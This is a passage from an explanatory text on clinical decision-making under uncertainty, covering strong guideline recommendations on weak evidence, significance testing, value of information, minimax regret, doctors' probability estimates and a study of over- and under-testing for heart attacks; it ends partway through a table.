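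GRADE also allows strong recommendations on weak evidence in five situations, which Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) illustrate in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| A treatment might save life in an emergency | For amphotericin, a toxic drug, in life-threatening fungal infection |
| The benefit is doubtful and the harm well established | Against injecting anesthetic behind the eye for cataract surgery, when drops will do |
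| Benefits seem similar, and one option is clearly safer or cheaper | For antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach removal in a lymphoma linked to bacteria |
| Benefits are known to be similar, and one option may be riskier | Against thyroid hormones for a mildly underactive thyroid |
| The benefit is doubtful and the harm might be catastrophic | Against adding a second anti-clotting drug in chronic artery disease |

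MAGICapp's guidance, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, describes these as cases where a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. A rough calculation of expected utility also gives a clear answer in these cases. Suppose that amphotericin's toxicity lowers each patient's utility by 0.05, and that the drug, if it works better than the alternative, saves 30 more patients in 100. Even a one-in-five chance that it works better gives an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, which outweighs the toxicity.

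### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence much more often than GRADE advises. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander, Bero and colleagues, 2014) examined 43 WHO guidelines produced with GRADE between 2007 and 2012. Of their 456 recommendations, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (about 55 percent) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

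That figure alone doesn't show that the advice was bad. Alexander (2015), in *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, a doctoral thesis, reports what a team of reviewers found when they sorted the 160 recommendations:

| Reviewers' judgment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fits one of GRADE's five exceptions | 25 | 16% |
| The evidence was better than the panel's rating | 33 | 21% |
| Plain good practice that needed no rating | 29 | 18% |
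| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

In the second and third groups, the strong advice was reasonable, but the panels had rated the evidence too low. For example, one panel strongly recommended a drug to prevent tuberculosis in children with HIV who lived with an infected person. The panel rated the evidence very low because nobody had run a suitable trial in children, but the reviewers thought trials in adults justified a moderate rating. The last group, which makes up 16 percent of all 456 recommendations, is the real problem. The reviewers worked only from the published guidelines. Several had helped develop GRADE, so a less committed team might have counted fewer errors.

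Alexander and colleagues then interviewed 13 people who had worked on the guidelines, most of them panel chairs. Many saw little value in conditional recommendations, and one said that such a recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on". They feared that health ministries with tight budgets would fund only what WHO strongly recommended, and that patients in poor countries would lose access to the rest. Some described political pressure, or reluctance to express doubt about a treatment that doctors had used for decades. Others were more confident in the treatment than their own rating implied. In separate interviews, five specialists in GRADE methods also blamed panel members' conflicts of interest.

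Another reason was that the treatment seemed to do little harm. A panel strongly recommended massaging the uterus to stop bleeding after childbirth, despite very weak evidence, because massage costs nothing and causes little discomfort. This expected-utility argument is sound if massage really is harmless. The reviewers objected that massage might delay more effective treatment, which would harm a woman who is bleeding heavily. Both sides were arguing about consequences, but the panel may not have considered the risk of delay.

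The fear that ministries ignore conditional advice is a different kind of reason, because it concerns the effect of the word "strong". The fear may be correct. But a doctor who reads "strong" as describing how well the treatment works will be misled, and will have less reason to trust the label next time.

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* gives a figure similar to WHO's for one set of national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations rested on low- or very low-certainty evidence or on no studies at all. Yao and colleagues found 232 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence in American heart guidelines, only 26 of which fitted GRADE's exceptions. In cancer guidelines, 40 of 122 such recommendations did. Of the heart guidelines' strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, 115 relied on expert consensus, and 113 of those favored doing something. If panels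 were mainly responding to the risk of catastrophic harm, more of their advice would have been against treatments.

### Does a difference have to be statistically significant?

Doctors often take a treatment seriously only once a trial has shown a statistically significant benefit. By convention, this means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the treatments were equally good. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that the choice between treatments should instead depend on which has the higher expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. He held that uncertainty about the difference matters for deciding whether to gather more evidence.

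Suppose a trial gives each of two treatments to 100 patients. The old one cures 60 and the new one 68, with equal costs and side effects. The difference is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 24 percent of the time. But someone with no other information should put the chance that the new treatment is better at about 88 percent. A doctor who keeps prescribing the old one until the result is significant is choosing the treatment that is probably worse.

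The economist Charles Manski makes a related criticism in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty* (2017), objecting that significance tests treat the two possible errors unequally and ignore how much each would harm patients. The following table multiplies the chance of each error by the harm it would cause, for two ways of using a trial with 100 patients in each group.

| True cure rates | Adopt the new treatment only if significantly better | Adopt whichever did better in the trial |
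|---|---|---|
| Old 60%, new 68% | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Old 60%, new 52% | Almost 0 | 1.0 |

*(Expected cures lost per 100 later patients)*

A doctor who relies on the significance test will almost never adopt a worse treatment, but will reject the better one 78 percent of the time. Picking the treatment that did better in the trial keeps the expected loss small, whichever treatment is actually better. Manski cites work by Jörg Stoye showing that this rule makes the largest possible expected loss as small as it can be, or nearly so, in many common settings.

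Trials may overstate the benefits of new treatments, which is a good reason to distrust the figure of 68 percent but doesn't justify the 5 percent rule. Researchers may publish only their successes, and Manski warns against "wishful extrapolation" from the patients and outcomes in a trial to those in ordinary practice. If experience suggests that about two thirds of new treatments of this kind have cure rates within 5 percentage points of the old one's, and that they are as often worse as better, combining that experience with the trial reduces the expected advantage from 8 points to about 3. The new treatment is still the better choice unless its side effects outweigh 3 extra cures in 100.

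A stronger reply is that a health service may find it hard to reverse a decision. Once doctors have adopted a treatment, patients may refuse to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the treatment's maker has little reason to pay for a trial. Choosing the treatment that looks better now can therefore make it harder to learn whether it is better.

### What more evidence is worth

Analysts can put a number on this loss. In the opening example, a doctor who thinks the two possibilities equally likely expects to cure 65 patients in 100 with the new treatment. If a perfect study could first reveal the true cure rate, the doctor would use the new treatment if it cured 80 percent and the old one otherwise. The expected result would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 cures. The difference, 5 cures per 100 patients, is the *value of information*:

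| Chance that the new treatment cures 80% | Best choice now | Expected cures now | Expected cures after a perfect study | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Old | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| 33% | Either | 60 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | New | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| 90% | New | 77 | 78 | 1 |

*(Cures per 100 patients)*

Information is most valuable when the two treatments have equal expected outcomes, just as a diagnostic test is most valuable when the probability of disease is at the treatment threshold. These figures are upper limits because a real study leaves some uncertainty.

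Now suppose that 1,000 patients a year will need treatment over the next ten years, and that a trial is possible only if the health service holds the new treatment back until the trial ends. Adopting the treatment at once gives an expected 6,500 cures. If we ignore the few patients who get the new treatment during the trial, a three-year trial gives an expected 3 × 600 = 1,800 cures while it runs and 7 × 700 = 4,900 afterward, or 6,700 in all, so it is worth the wait. If the trial took more than five years, adopting the treatment immediately would be better.

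A health service can have good reason to hold back a treatment that looks better, but whether it does depends on how many patients stand to gain and how long the trial would take, neither of which a significance test measures. British public bodies have funded work of this kind, including pilot studies, according to the University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*.

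The calculation is less useful to a doctor with one patient. Among the 3,000 people who fall ill during the trial, the expected number of cures is 5 per 100 lower than it would have been with the new treatment, and only people who fall ill later benefit. A doctor whose only duty is to the present patient would prescribe the new treatment today.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations need a value for $q$, and a doctor may have no good way to choose one. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called *ambiguity*. Manski argues that it is common in medicine because research often shows only that a probability lies within some range.

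Evidence is sometimes weak because data are missing. Manski and Joel Horowitz reanalyzed a trial of six blood-pressure treatments and a placebo in which some patients had dropped out or lacked a laboratory measurement. They calculated the lowest and highest success rates that the missing results could produce, rather than guessing those results. Among patients with a low response in renin, a substance involved in controlling blood pressure, one treatment succeeded in 66 to 76 percent and no other could exceed 66 percent, so the choice was clear. Among patients with a high response, the ranges for four treatments overlapped, and the top two were 64 to 86 percent and 63 to 84 percent. The data ruled out the placebo and two of the drugs but did not show which of the other four was best.

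A doctor may also know something about the patient that researchers did not record. Suppose that 10 percent of women with a certain profile will develop a disease, and that 40 percent of them have a family history that the studies ignored. If $P$ is the overall risk and $w$ the share of women with the family history, their own risk must lie between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P-(1-w)}{w}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{P}{w}\right)$$

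Here the limits are 0 percent, if no cases occur in women with the family history, and 25 percent, if all of them do.

Modest assumptions can narrow such ranges a great deal. According to American life tables, a 50-year-old white man lives another 29.7 years on average. Using only that figure and the share of men with high blood pressure, Manski calculates that the average for those with high blood pressure could be from 15.6 to 42 years. Manski then assumes that high blood pressure doesn't lengthen life, and that black men live up to 2.5 years less than white men with the same blood-pressure status. These assumptions narrow the range to between 16.3 and 25.4 years.

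### Maximin and minimax regret

If a range is still too wide to settle the decision, Manski recommends first discarding any treatment that is certainly worse than another. Several rules for choosing among the rest are reasonable, but none is uniquely correct. A doctor can maximize expected utility if they can put a believable probability on each possibility, and otherwise may prefer a rule that works without probabilities.

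Maximin goes by each treatment's worst possible result. *Minimax regret* looks at how far each treatment might fall short of the best choice available. This shortfall is its regret, which here means a quantity and not an emotion. The rule picks the treatment whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the opening example:

| | If the new treatment cures 50% | If it cures 80% | Worst result | Largest regret |
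|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| New treatment | 50 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

Maximin favors the old treatment, because its worst outcome is 60 and the new treatment's is 50. Minimax regret favors the new one, because wrongly choosing it loses at most 10 points, while wrongly rejecting it could lose 20. Expected value also favors the new one if $q$ is above one third.

The rules can disagree in the same way about the woman with the family history. Suppose a drug would prevent the disease, but its side effects make it worthwhile only if her risk is above 15 percent. Her risk is between 0 and 25 percent. Manski shows that in such a case maximin amounts to assuming the highest possible risk, 25 percent, so she should take the drug. Minimax regret amounts to assuming the midpoint, 12.5 percent, so she should not. A doctor who maximizes expected utility would use a best estimate,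 which could be above or below 15 percent.

Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". If the new treatment might cure either 59 percent or 100 percent of patients, a doctor following maximin would still choose the old one, which cures 60 percent, giving up a possible gain of 40 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 1.

Minimax regret is more balanced, but it depends heavily on which possibilities the analyst lists. If the new treatment's worst possible cure rate were 39 percent instead of 50, its largest regret would be 21, and the rule would favor the old treatment, however unlikely that result was. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the decision. Suppose a third treatment would cure 75 percent of patients if the new one cures 50, and only 30 percent if the new one cures 80. The largest regrets are then 20 for the old treatment, 25 for the new one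 and 50 for the third. The rule picks the old treatment, although the doctor has learned nothing new about the other two.

Expected utility has neither problem, and the doctor in the example only has to judge whether $q$ is above or below one third. If the doctor can't tell, the expected results may be close, and it is reasonable to decide based on the patient's attitude to risk.

### Should similar patients get different treatments?

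So far, everyone has received the same treatment. Manski argues that a health planner who doesn't know which treatment is better should often divide similar patients between them at random, much as an investor spreads money over several stocks. Let $M_{\text{new}}$ be the largest possible loss from wrongly withholding the new treatment, here 20 points, and $M_{\text{old}}$ the largest possible loss from wrongly giving it, here 10. Under minimax regret, the share of patients who should receive the new treatment is

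$$\frac{M_{\text{new}}}{M_{\text{old}}+M_{\text{new}}} = \frac{20}{10+20} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the new treatment cures 50 percent, the two thirds of patients who get it each lose 10 percentage points, an average loss of 6.7 across all patients. If it cures 80 percent, the one third who get the old treatment each lose 20 points, again an average of 6.7. Giving everyone the new treatment risks an average loss of 10 points, and giving everyone the old one risks 20.

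Dividing patients at random also produces evidence. The planner can compare the groups' results each year and shift later patients toward the treatment that does better, a policy Manski calls *adaptive diversification*. In the example, the planner would learn as much by giving everyone the new treatment, because the old one's cure rate is already known. When both cure rates are uncertain, the planner needs to try both treatments.

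This goes against a major aim of clinical guidelines. Health services in Britain and the United States have long tried to reduce "unwarranted variation", which the researcher John Wennberg defines as variation that illness and patients' preferences don't explain. Manski accepts that similar patients should get the same care when doctors know the probabilities. When they don't, doctors can reasonably interpret the evidence differently or use different decision rules, and Manski sees no reason to presume that the resulting variation is a fault.

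Much of the variation in real practice, however, comes from habits such as surgeons in one town operating because they trained that way, while those in the next town prescribe drugs. Patients are not assigned to these treatments at random, and the towns may differ in wealth, age and general health, so comparing their results is poor evidence about the treatments. Manski's argument also doesn't justify using a treatment that the evidence has already ruled out, such as either of the two inferior blood-pressure drugs.

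Diversification also helps the planner more than the patient, so Asch and Hershey's objection to treating patients like a portfolio applies fully here. If the doctor thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the third of patients who receive the old treatment have an expected cure rate of 60 percent when they could have had 65. Manski replies that doctors who don't know which treatment is better can ethically give either. That is persuasive when they have no grounds for a preference, but a doctor who prefers one treatment should tell the patient. Researchers running a randomized trial deal with this openly by asking patients whether they are willing to let chance decide.

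## How well do doctors judge the probabilities?

A doctor can apply a treatment threshold of 10 percent only if they can tell whether a patient's chance of disease is 5 percent or 30 percent. The doctor has to estimate that chance from the patient's history and symptoms before a test, then revise it after seeing the result. Most researchers have studied these skills by asking doctors to estimate probabilities. A large study of heart attacks instead examined which patients doctors sent for tests and what happened to the patients they didn't send.

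### What a positive result means

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that one person in 1,000 has and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing else is known about that person.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. If $p$ is the probability of disease before the test, then

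$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{p\cdot\text{sens}}{p\cdot\text{sens} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The top line is the share of all people who have the disease and test positive. The bottom line is the share who test positive for any reason. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, so assume that it is perfect:

$$\frac{0.001\times 1}{0.001\times 1 + 0.999\times 0.05} = \frac{0.001}{0.05095} \approx 2\%$$

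Only 11 of the 60 gave this answer. The most common answer was 95 percent, which is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. Decades later, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and students answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (2014).

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A test result multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here that is 1/0.05, or 20, so the odds rise from 1/999 to 20/999. The positive result is strong evidence, but the disease is so rare that the patient still probably doesn't have it.

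Counting people makes the question easier still. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so only one in 51 people with a positive result is ill. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that such counts, which they call *natural frequencies*, improve people's reasoning. Doctors given the usual percentages reach the right answer only about 10 percent of the time, according to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer reported that doctors given natural frequencies were right 46 percent of the time. Pictures seem to help too. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 8 percent of clinicians'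 estimates were right when they saw the test's sensitivity and specificity, and 73 percent when they saw a graphic.

Natural frequencies help, though even with them about half the answers in Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's study were wrong. They help only with the arithmetic, and in practice nobody gives the doctor a figure like "one in 1,000" to start from.

### Estimates for ordinary patients

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) described four patients to 553 American primary care practitioners, nearly nine in ten of them physicians. The researchers asked them to estimate the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published research.

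| | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart (stress test) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection (urine culture) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

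*(Median estimate, with the range from research in brackets)*

The median estimate was too high in all twelve cases. For the mammogram, the main error was the starting point. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 13 to 33, so a doctor who starts at 5 percent and applies Bayes' rule correctly should end up between 41 and 63 percent. The median answer of 50 percent falls in that range, but the real starting point was about a twentieth of 5 percent, so better arithmetic would do little to improve the answer. For the stress test, the doctors also misjudged the test. Its likelihood ratio is only 2 to 2.7, so better arithmetic would help by taking a doctor from 10 percent to about 20 percent instead of 70.

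An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. About 73 percent of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. The patient still had a 10 to 19 percent chance of pneumonia after that result, which may well be above the treatment threshold for a safe antibiotic. Treatment is harder to defend in the urinary case, where 71 percent of the practitioners would have given antibiotics after a positive culture to a man who had bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating.

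Ataç and colleagues put similar cases to 414 family physicians in Istanbul and again found overestimates in every case. The physicians gave a woman with a positive smear test a 50 percent chance of cervical cancer, when the correct figure was 0.14 percent. They came closest with a positive COVID-19 test, putting the chance of infection at 99 percent instead of 95. COVID was common at the time, so ignoring its prevalence led to a smaller error. Both surveys also included a version of the 1978 question that stated the sensitivity, and the median answer in both was still 95 percent.

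### Disagreement between doctors

Doctors' estimates vary widely around the medians. After a positive mammogram, a quarter of Morgan's practitioners put the chance of cancer at 30 percent or less and another quarter at 80 percent or more. Such variation does harm even when the average is right. If a patient has a 20 percent chance of disease and the treatment threshold is 15 percent, doctors whose estimates are spread evenly between 5 and 35 percent are right on average, but a third of them will wrongly withhold treatment.

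In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model, each of Morgan's cases 100 times. On the urinary case before testing, its median estimate was 26 percent, further from the truth than the clinicians' median of 20 percent. But its average error was smaller, 26 percentage points against 32, because its estimates varied less and some clinicians gave very high ones.

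Doctors also sometimes underestimate the probability of disease. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians read written descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of flu. Compared with a statistical prediction rule, 56 percent of the estimates were too high and 21 percent were too low. Most of the low estimates were for patients who probably did have flu. If doctors make the same mistakes with dangerous diseases, they will test some patients needlessly and fail to test others who need it.

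Surveys can't show whether this happens. More than half of Morgan's practitioners were still in training, and one remarked that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024), Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have known the right probabilities but reported how ready they were to act, which raised their figures for diseases that are dangerous to miss. Nixon and colleagues calculate that the answers would make sense if doctors thought undertreating was about 16 times as bad as overtreating for pneumonia, 17 times for breast cancer and 21 times for heart disease. An older study of doctors' attitudes to pneumonia suggests a similar ratio, about 15.

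This could explain part of the exaggeration, but Nixon and colleagues have not tested it, and it doesn't fit all the answers. By their formula, the typical estimate of 5 percent after a *negative* mammogram implies a ratio above 100. Fear of missing a dangerous disease also doesn't easily explain an answer of 95 percent when the question doesn't name the disease.

### Who gets a test for a heart attack?

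In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied doctors' actions instead of their stated probabilities. An emergency doctor who suspects that a blockage is cutting off blood to a patient's heart can choose between two main tests. A stress test, such as the exercise test, can show signs of a blockage. In catheterization, a cardiologist passes a tube into the heart's arteries and can open a blockage with a stent during the same procedure. A stress test costs about $4,000 and catheterization nearly $30,000, according to their appendix (2021). Catheterization also carries a small risk of stroke.

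The researchers obtained the records of a highly ranked American teaching hospital for January 2010 to May 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, for whom invasive treatment may be unsuitable. That left 246,265 visits by 129,859 people. They kept patients with seemingly unrelated complaints, such as a sprained ankle, because heart attacks can have unusual symptoms. Doctors ordered one of the two tests in 2.9 percent of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, and 14.6 percent of tests did.

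They then used machine learning to predict how likely each patient was to test positive. The model used up to 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including age, sex, the main symptom, and the diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs from the previous two years. They trained it on one group of patients and checked its predictions on a second group. The next table divides the tested patients in the second group into fifths by predicted risk. The last column applies the same cutoffs to everyone who came to the emergency department.

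| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all such patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

Testing looks like good value on average, at $89,714 per year of life, but much of it is wasteful. If a year of life is worth $150,000, a common American yardstick, the hospital should have dropped 62 percent of its tests. Doctors may have noticed something worrying about the low-risk patients that wasn't in the model, but the tests found hardly any blockages, so whatever the doctors noticed was a poor guide. The cost figures depend on how much treatment helps, which the researchers took from clinical trials. Even on the most favorable estimates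 of that benefit, tests in the bottom two groups cost more than $250,000 per year of life.

The last column suggests that doctors also make the opposite mistake. They tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group, although more than 40 percent of those tests were positive.

### What the doctor can see and the model can't

The low testing rate in the highest-risk group doesn't prove that doctors missed anyone. Doctors have information that wasn't in the model, such as whether a patient is pale and sweating, and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The untested patients may have been at lower risk than the model predicted.

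Mullainathan and Obermeyer accept that this is partly true. If the model had been right about every high-risk patient who went untested, testing them all would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. They consider that implausible. When they added ECGs to the model, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had one, so doctors were evidently making good use of the ECGs.

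So the researchers judged the doctors by what happened to the untested patients. They counted how many died, had a heart attack confirmed by a blood test, or had a dangerous heart rhythm within 30 days. Widely used medical guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of such an event is above 2 percent. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1 percent, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 8.3 percent among untested patients whose predicted risk would have put them in the top fifth of tested patients. This group made up less than 1 percent of the untested patients. If doctors had left them untested because they could see that the danger was low, far fewer should have come to harm.

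Doctors might also recognize the danger but skip the test because they know the patient is too frail for a stent or surgery, though the patients' ages give some reason to doubt this. The high-risk untested patients averaged 58.5 years, close to the 57.8 of those who had tests, while patients with a recorded reason not to treat averaged 68.5. ECGs and blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, give better evidence. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders both, even for a patient too frail for surgery, because the results guide drug treatment and monitoring. In the highest-risk quarter, 19 percent of patients had neither an ECG nor a test for blockage. Doctors apparently did not suspect a heart attack in these patients, yet 4.3 percent had a serious event within 30 days, as did 6.6 percent of patients with neither a test for blockage nor a troponin result.

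This is a strong answer to the objection because it shows that doctors failed to suspect a problem in some patients who were in danger. But it can't show that a test would have helped them, since some may have died of other causes.

### Comparing shifts

Ideally, researchers would test some high-risk patients at random and see whether they lived longer than the others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to approximate this by comparing patients who arrived during different shifts. Triage nurses see each patient first, and what they pass on can affect whether the doctor orders a test. One nurse may mention that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another may attribute the sweating to the weather and not mention it. Whether a patient gets a team whose patients are tested more often depends largely on when they happen to arrive.

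For each patient, the researchers calculated the shift's testing rate from the other patients on that shift, so that the patient's own symptoms could not affect it. They adjusted for predicted risk, hour, day of the week and time of year. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and differed only slightly in predicted risk.

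Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to patients' health overall, as one would expect if most extra tests go to people who don't need them. But patients in the highest-risk group were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year if they arrived on the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest, a reduction of about a third.

But a shift might affect patients in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that if better teams gave better care, low-risk patients should have benefited too, and they didn't. That rules out a general improvement in care, but not one limited to heart patients, such as faster treatment with blood thinners.

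The size of the benefit is also doubtful. The standard error is nearly half the estimate, so the true reduction in deaths could be between a few tenths of a percentage point and about 5 points. By the researchers' figures, doctors tested 32 percent of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing and 6 percent in the quarter with the least. A fall of 2.5 points would then mean roughly one life saved for every ten extra tests. But ten tests in this group find about four blockages, and the researchers assume that treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter, so ten tests would save one life only if nearly every untreated blockage were fatal. The comparison of shifts is better evidence that testing helps these patients than of how much it helps.

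In their most cautious estimate, the researchers assume that only the highest-risk group should have more tests, and only as many as the highest-testing shifts already do. That would add 16 percent to the current number of tests. If the low-value tests were also cut, the hospital would do 47 percent fewer tests overall, and 29 percent of the tests it did would be on patients doctors now miss. The cost per year of life would fall from $89,714 to $59,390.

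The researchers also found the problem nationally, in records of 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance program mainly for older people. They classed 53 percent of tests as unnecessary and estimated that the number of patients doctors missed was at least 18 percent of the number tested. These records contain no ECGs, laboratory results or shift times, so the researchers could not repeat their checks on what doctors knew.

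### Why incentives alone don't explain it

Economists often blame excessive testing on incentives. An American hospital earns money from each test, and a doctor who misses a heart attack may face a lawsuit. Suppose that patients should have a test if their risk is above the testing threshold $t$. A simplified version of Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model of the doctor's decision is

$$\text{test if}\quad h > t - v$$

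where $h$ is the doctor's estimate of the risk and $v$ is the pull of incentives. If $h$ is accurate and $v$ is positive, the doctor tests too many people, but the extra ones are all just below the threshold and nobody above it goes without. A negative $v$, perhaps because the hospital is short of beds, has the opposite effect. No single value of $v$ can produce both mistakes. A doctor who tests a patient with a 1 percent risk and sends home one with a 20 percent risk has ranked the two wrongly.

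Incentives could still differ between patients. A lawyer might find it easier to sue over a missed heart attack in someone with chest pain than in someone with nausea, and a hospital might be less eager to test people without insurance. If $v$ is positive for some patients and negative for others, doctors who judge the probabilities accurately could still make both mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no sign that recent demand for tests affected a patient's chance of getting one, but they can't exclude every such incentive. They conclude only that incentives alone cannot *easily* explain the pattern. The evidence on patients who never had an ECG supports this conclusion, since an ECG is cheap and harmless and a doctor has little to gain by skipping it.

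If doctors misjudge risk, pressure to do fewer tests can be dangerous. Doctors in the quarter of shifts with the least testing tested the lowest-risk patients 87 percent less often than doctors in the quarter with the most testing, but they also tested the highest-risk patients 82 percent less often. Chance probably explains part of this, because doctors test only about two patients in an average shift and will test fewer in some shifts by luck. But luck matters much less across whole regions, and the Medicare records show that hospitals in regions that test less do so for patients at every level of risk.

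### Too few facts and too much chest pain

Random error probably doesn't fully explain why doctors tested some low-risk patients and missed some high-risk ones. Two models that the researchers trained on separate groups of patients agreed with each other much more closely than the doctors agreed with either, and the doctors' errors followed patterns.

To see how much information doctors use, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of simpler models, each limited to a certain number of variables. The model that best predicted which patients had a blockage used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted which patients doctors tested used 49. The information found only in the larger model helped predict whether a test would be positive but had no detectable relation to whether the doctor ordered one. Of the high-risk patients who went untested, 74 percent were in the fifth of patients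 whose risk the smaller model most understated.

The doctors gave roughly appropriate weight to most of the 49 variables. Here, they seem to do worse than statistical formulas because their reasoning is too simple. The classic view, from the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues, was that people do worse because their reasoning is too complicated. The comparison covers only facts in the record, and doctors may also weigh many things that aren't recorded.

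Doctors clearly gave too much weight to chest pain. It does make a heart attack more likely, but patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. More generally, doctors gave too much weight to symptoms and a little too much to age and other demographic facts. They gave too little to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

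Symptoms typical of a heart attack had the largest effect. The researchers tested a theory of stereotyping in which people judge the probability of a blockage $B$, given a symptom $M$, as

$$P(B\mid M)\times g\!\left(\frac{P(M\mid B)}{P(M\mid \text{no } B)}\right)$$

where $g$ rises with the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the symptom's likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule has already used to calculate $P(B\mid M)$. A doctor who thinks this way therefore counts it twice, overestimating the risk for patients with typical symptoms and underestimating it for those with dizziness or nausea. The 7 percent of patients with the most typical symptoms were 16 points more likely to have a test than their risk justified, the same increase as moving from the middle of the risk range to the 98th percentile.

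Doctors may know things that are not in the record, such as that a patient with "chest pain" described a crushing pain spreading down the arm. If such details had given doctors good reasons for their decisions, tests on these patients should have found more blockages than the full model predicted, but they did not. Mullainathan and Obermeyer still call their evidence on psychology only suggestive, because what doctors see may be related to the recorded facts in complicated ways.

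More experienced doctors seem to judge risk better. With each year since finishing their training, doctors tested the lowest-risk patients about 3 percent less often and the highest-risk patients about 1 percent more often. The researchers could not tell whether doctors improve with practice or whether those who judge risk well are more likely to stay in emergency medicine.

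## Do doctors treat at the point where benefits outweigh harms?

A doctor who judges the probability of disease correctly can still be too quick or too slow to treat. Suppose a drug helps patients who have the disease nine times as much as it harms those who don't. Treatment then does more good than harm on average when the chance of disease is above 10 percent, but a doctor gives the drug only above 40 percent. A safer drug lowers that threshold to 5 percent, and the doctor gives it above 25 percent. The doctor has responded sensibly to the better drug, but still withholds it from many patients who would on average gain from it.

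There is fairly good evidence that doctors treat more readily when a treatment's benefit is large compared with its harm. Whether they start treating at the probability the formula gives is a separate question, and the answer depends a great deal on which harms and costs the formula includes and how far one can believe what doctors say about their own thresholds.

### Inferring a threshold from decisions

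Researchers can work out a doctor's threshold without asking for it. In 1983 Eisenberg and Hershey gave physicians a written description of a patient, asked whether they would test, treat or do neither, and then supplied more information. A doctor who declines to treat at a 20 percent chance of disease but treats at 40 percent has a threshold between the two. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986) explains that researchers described a whole group by finding the range of probabilities that included the most individual thresholds. If one doctor's threshold lies between 20 and 40 percent and another's between 30 and 50, the range from 30 to 40 fits both.

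Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, used online vignettes with 200 American and Swiss clinicians. They varied the probability of disease at random, and each clinician chose to rule the disease out, order tests, or accept the diagnosis without testing. The answers gave a testing threshold and a test-treatment threshold for each group:

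| | Testing threshold, US | Testing threshold, Swiss | Test-treatment threshold, US | Test-treatment threshold, Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
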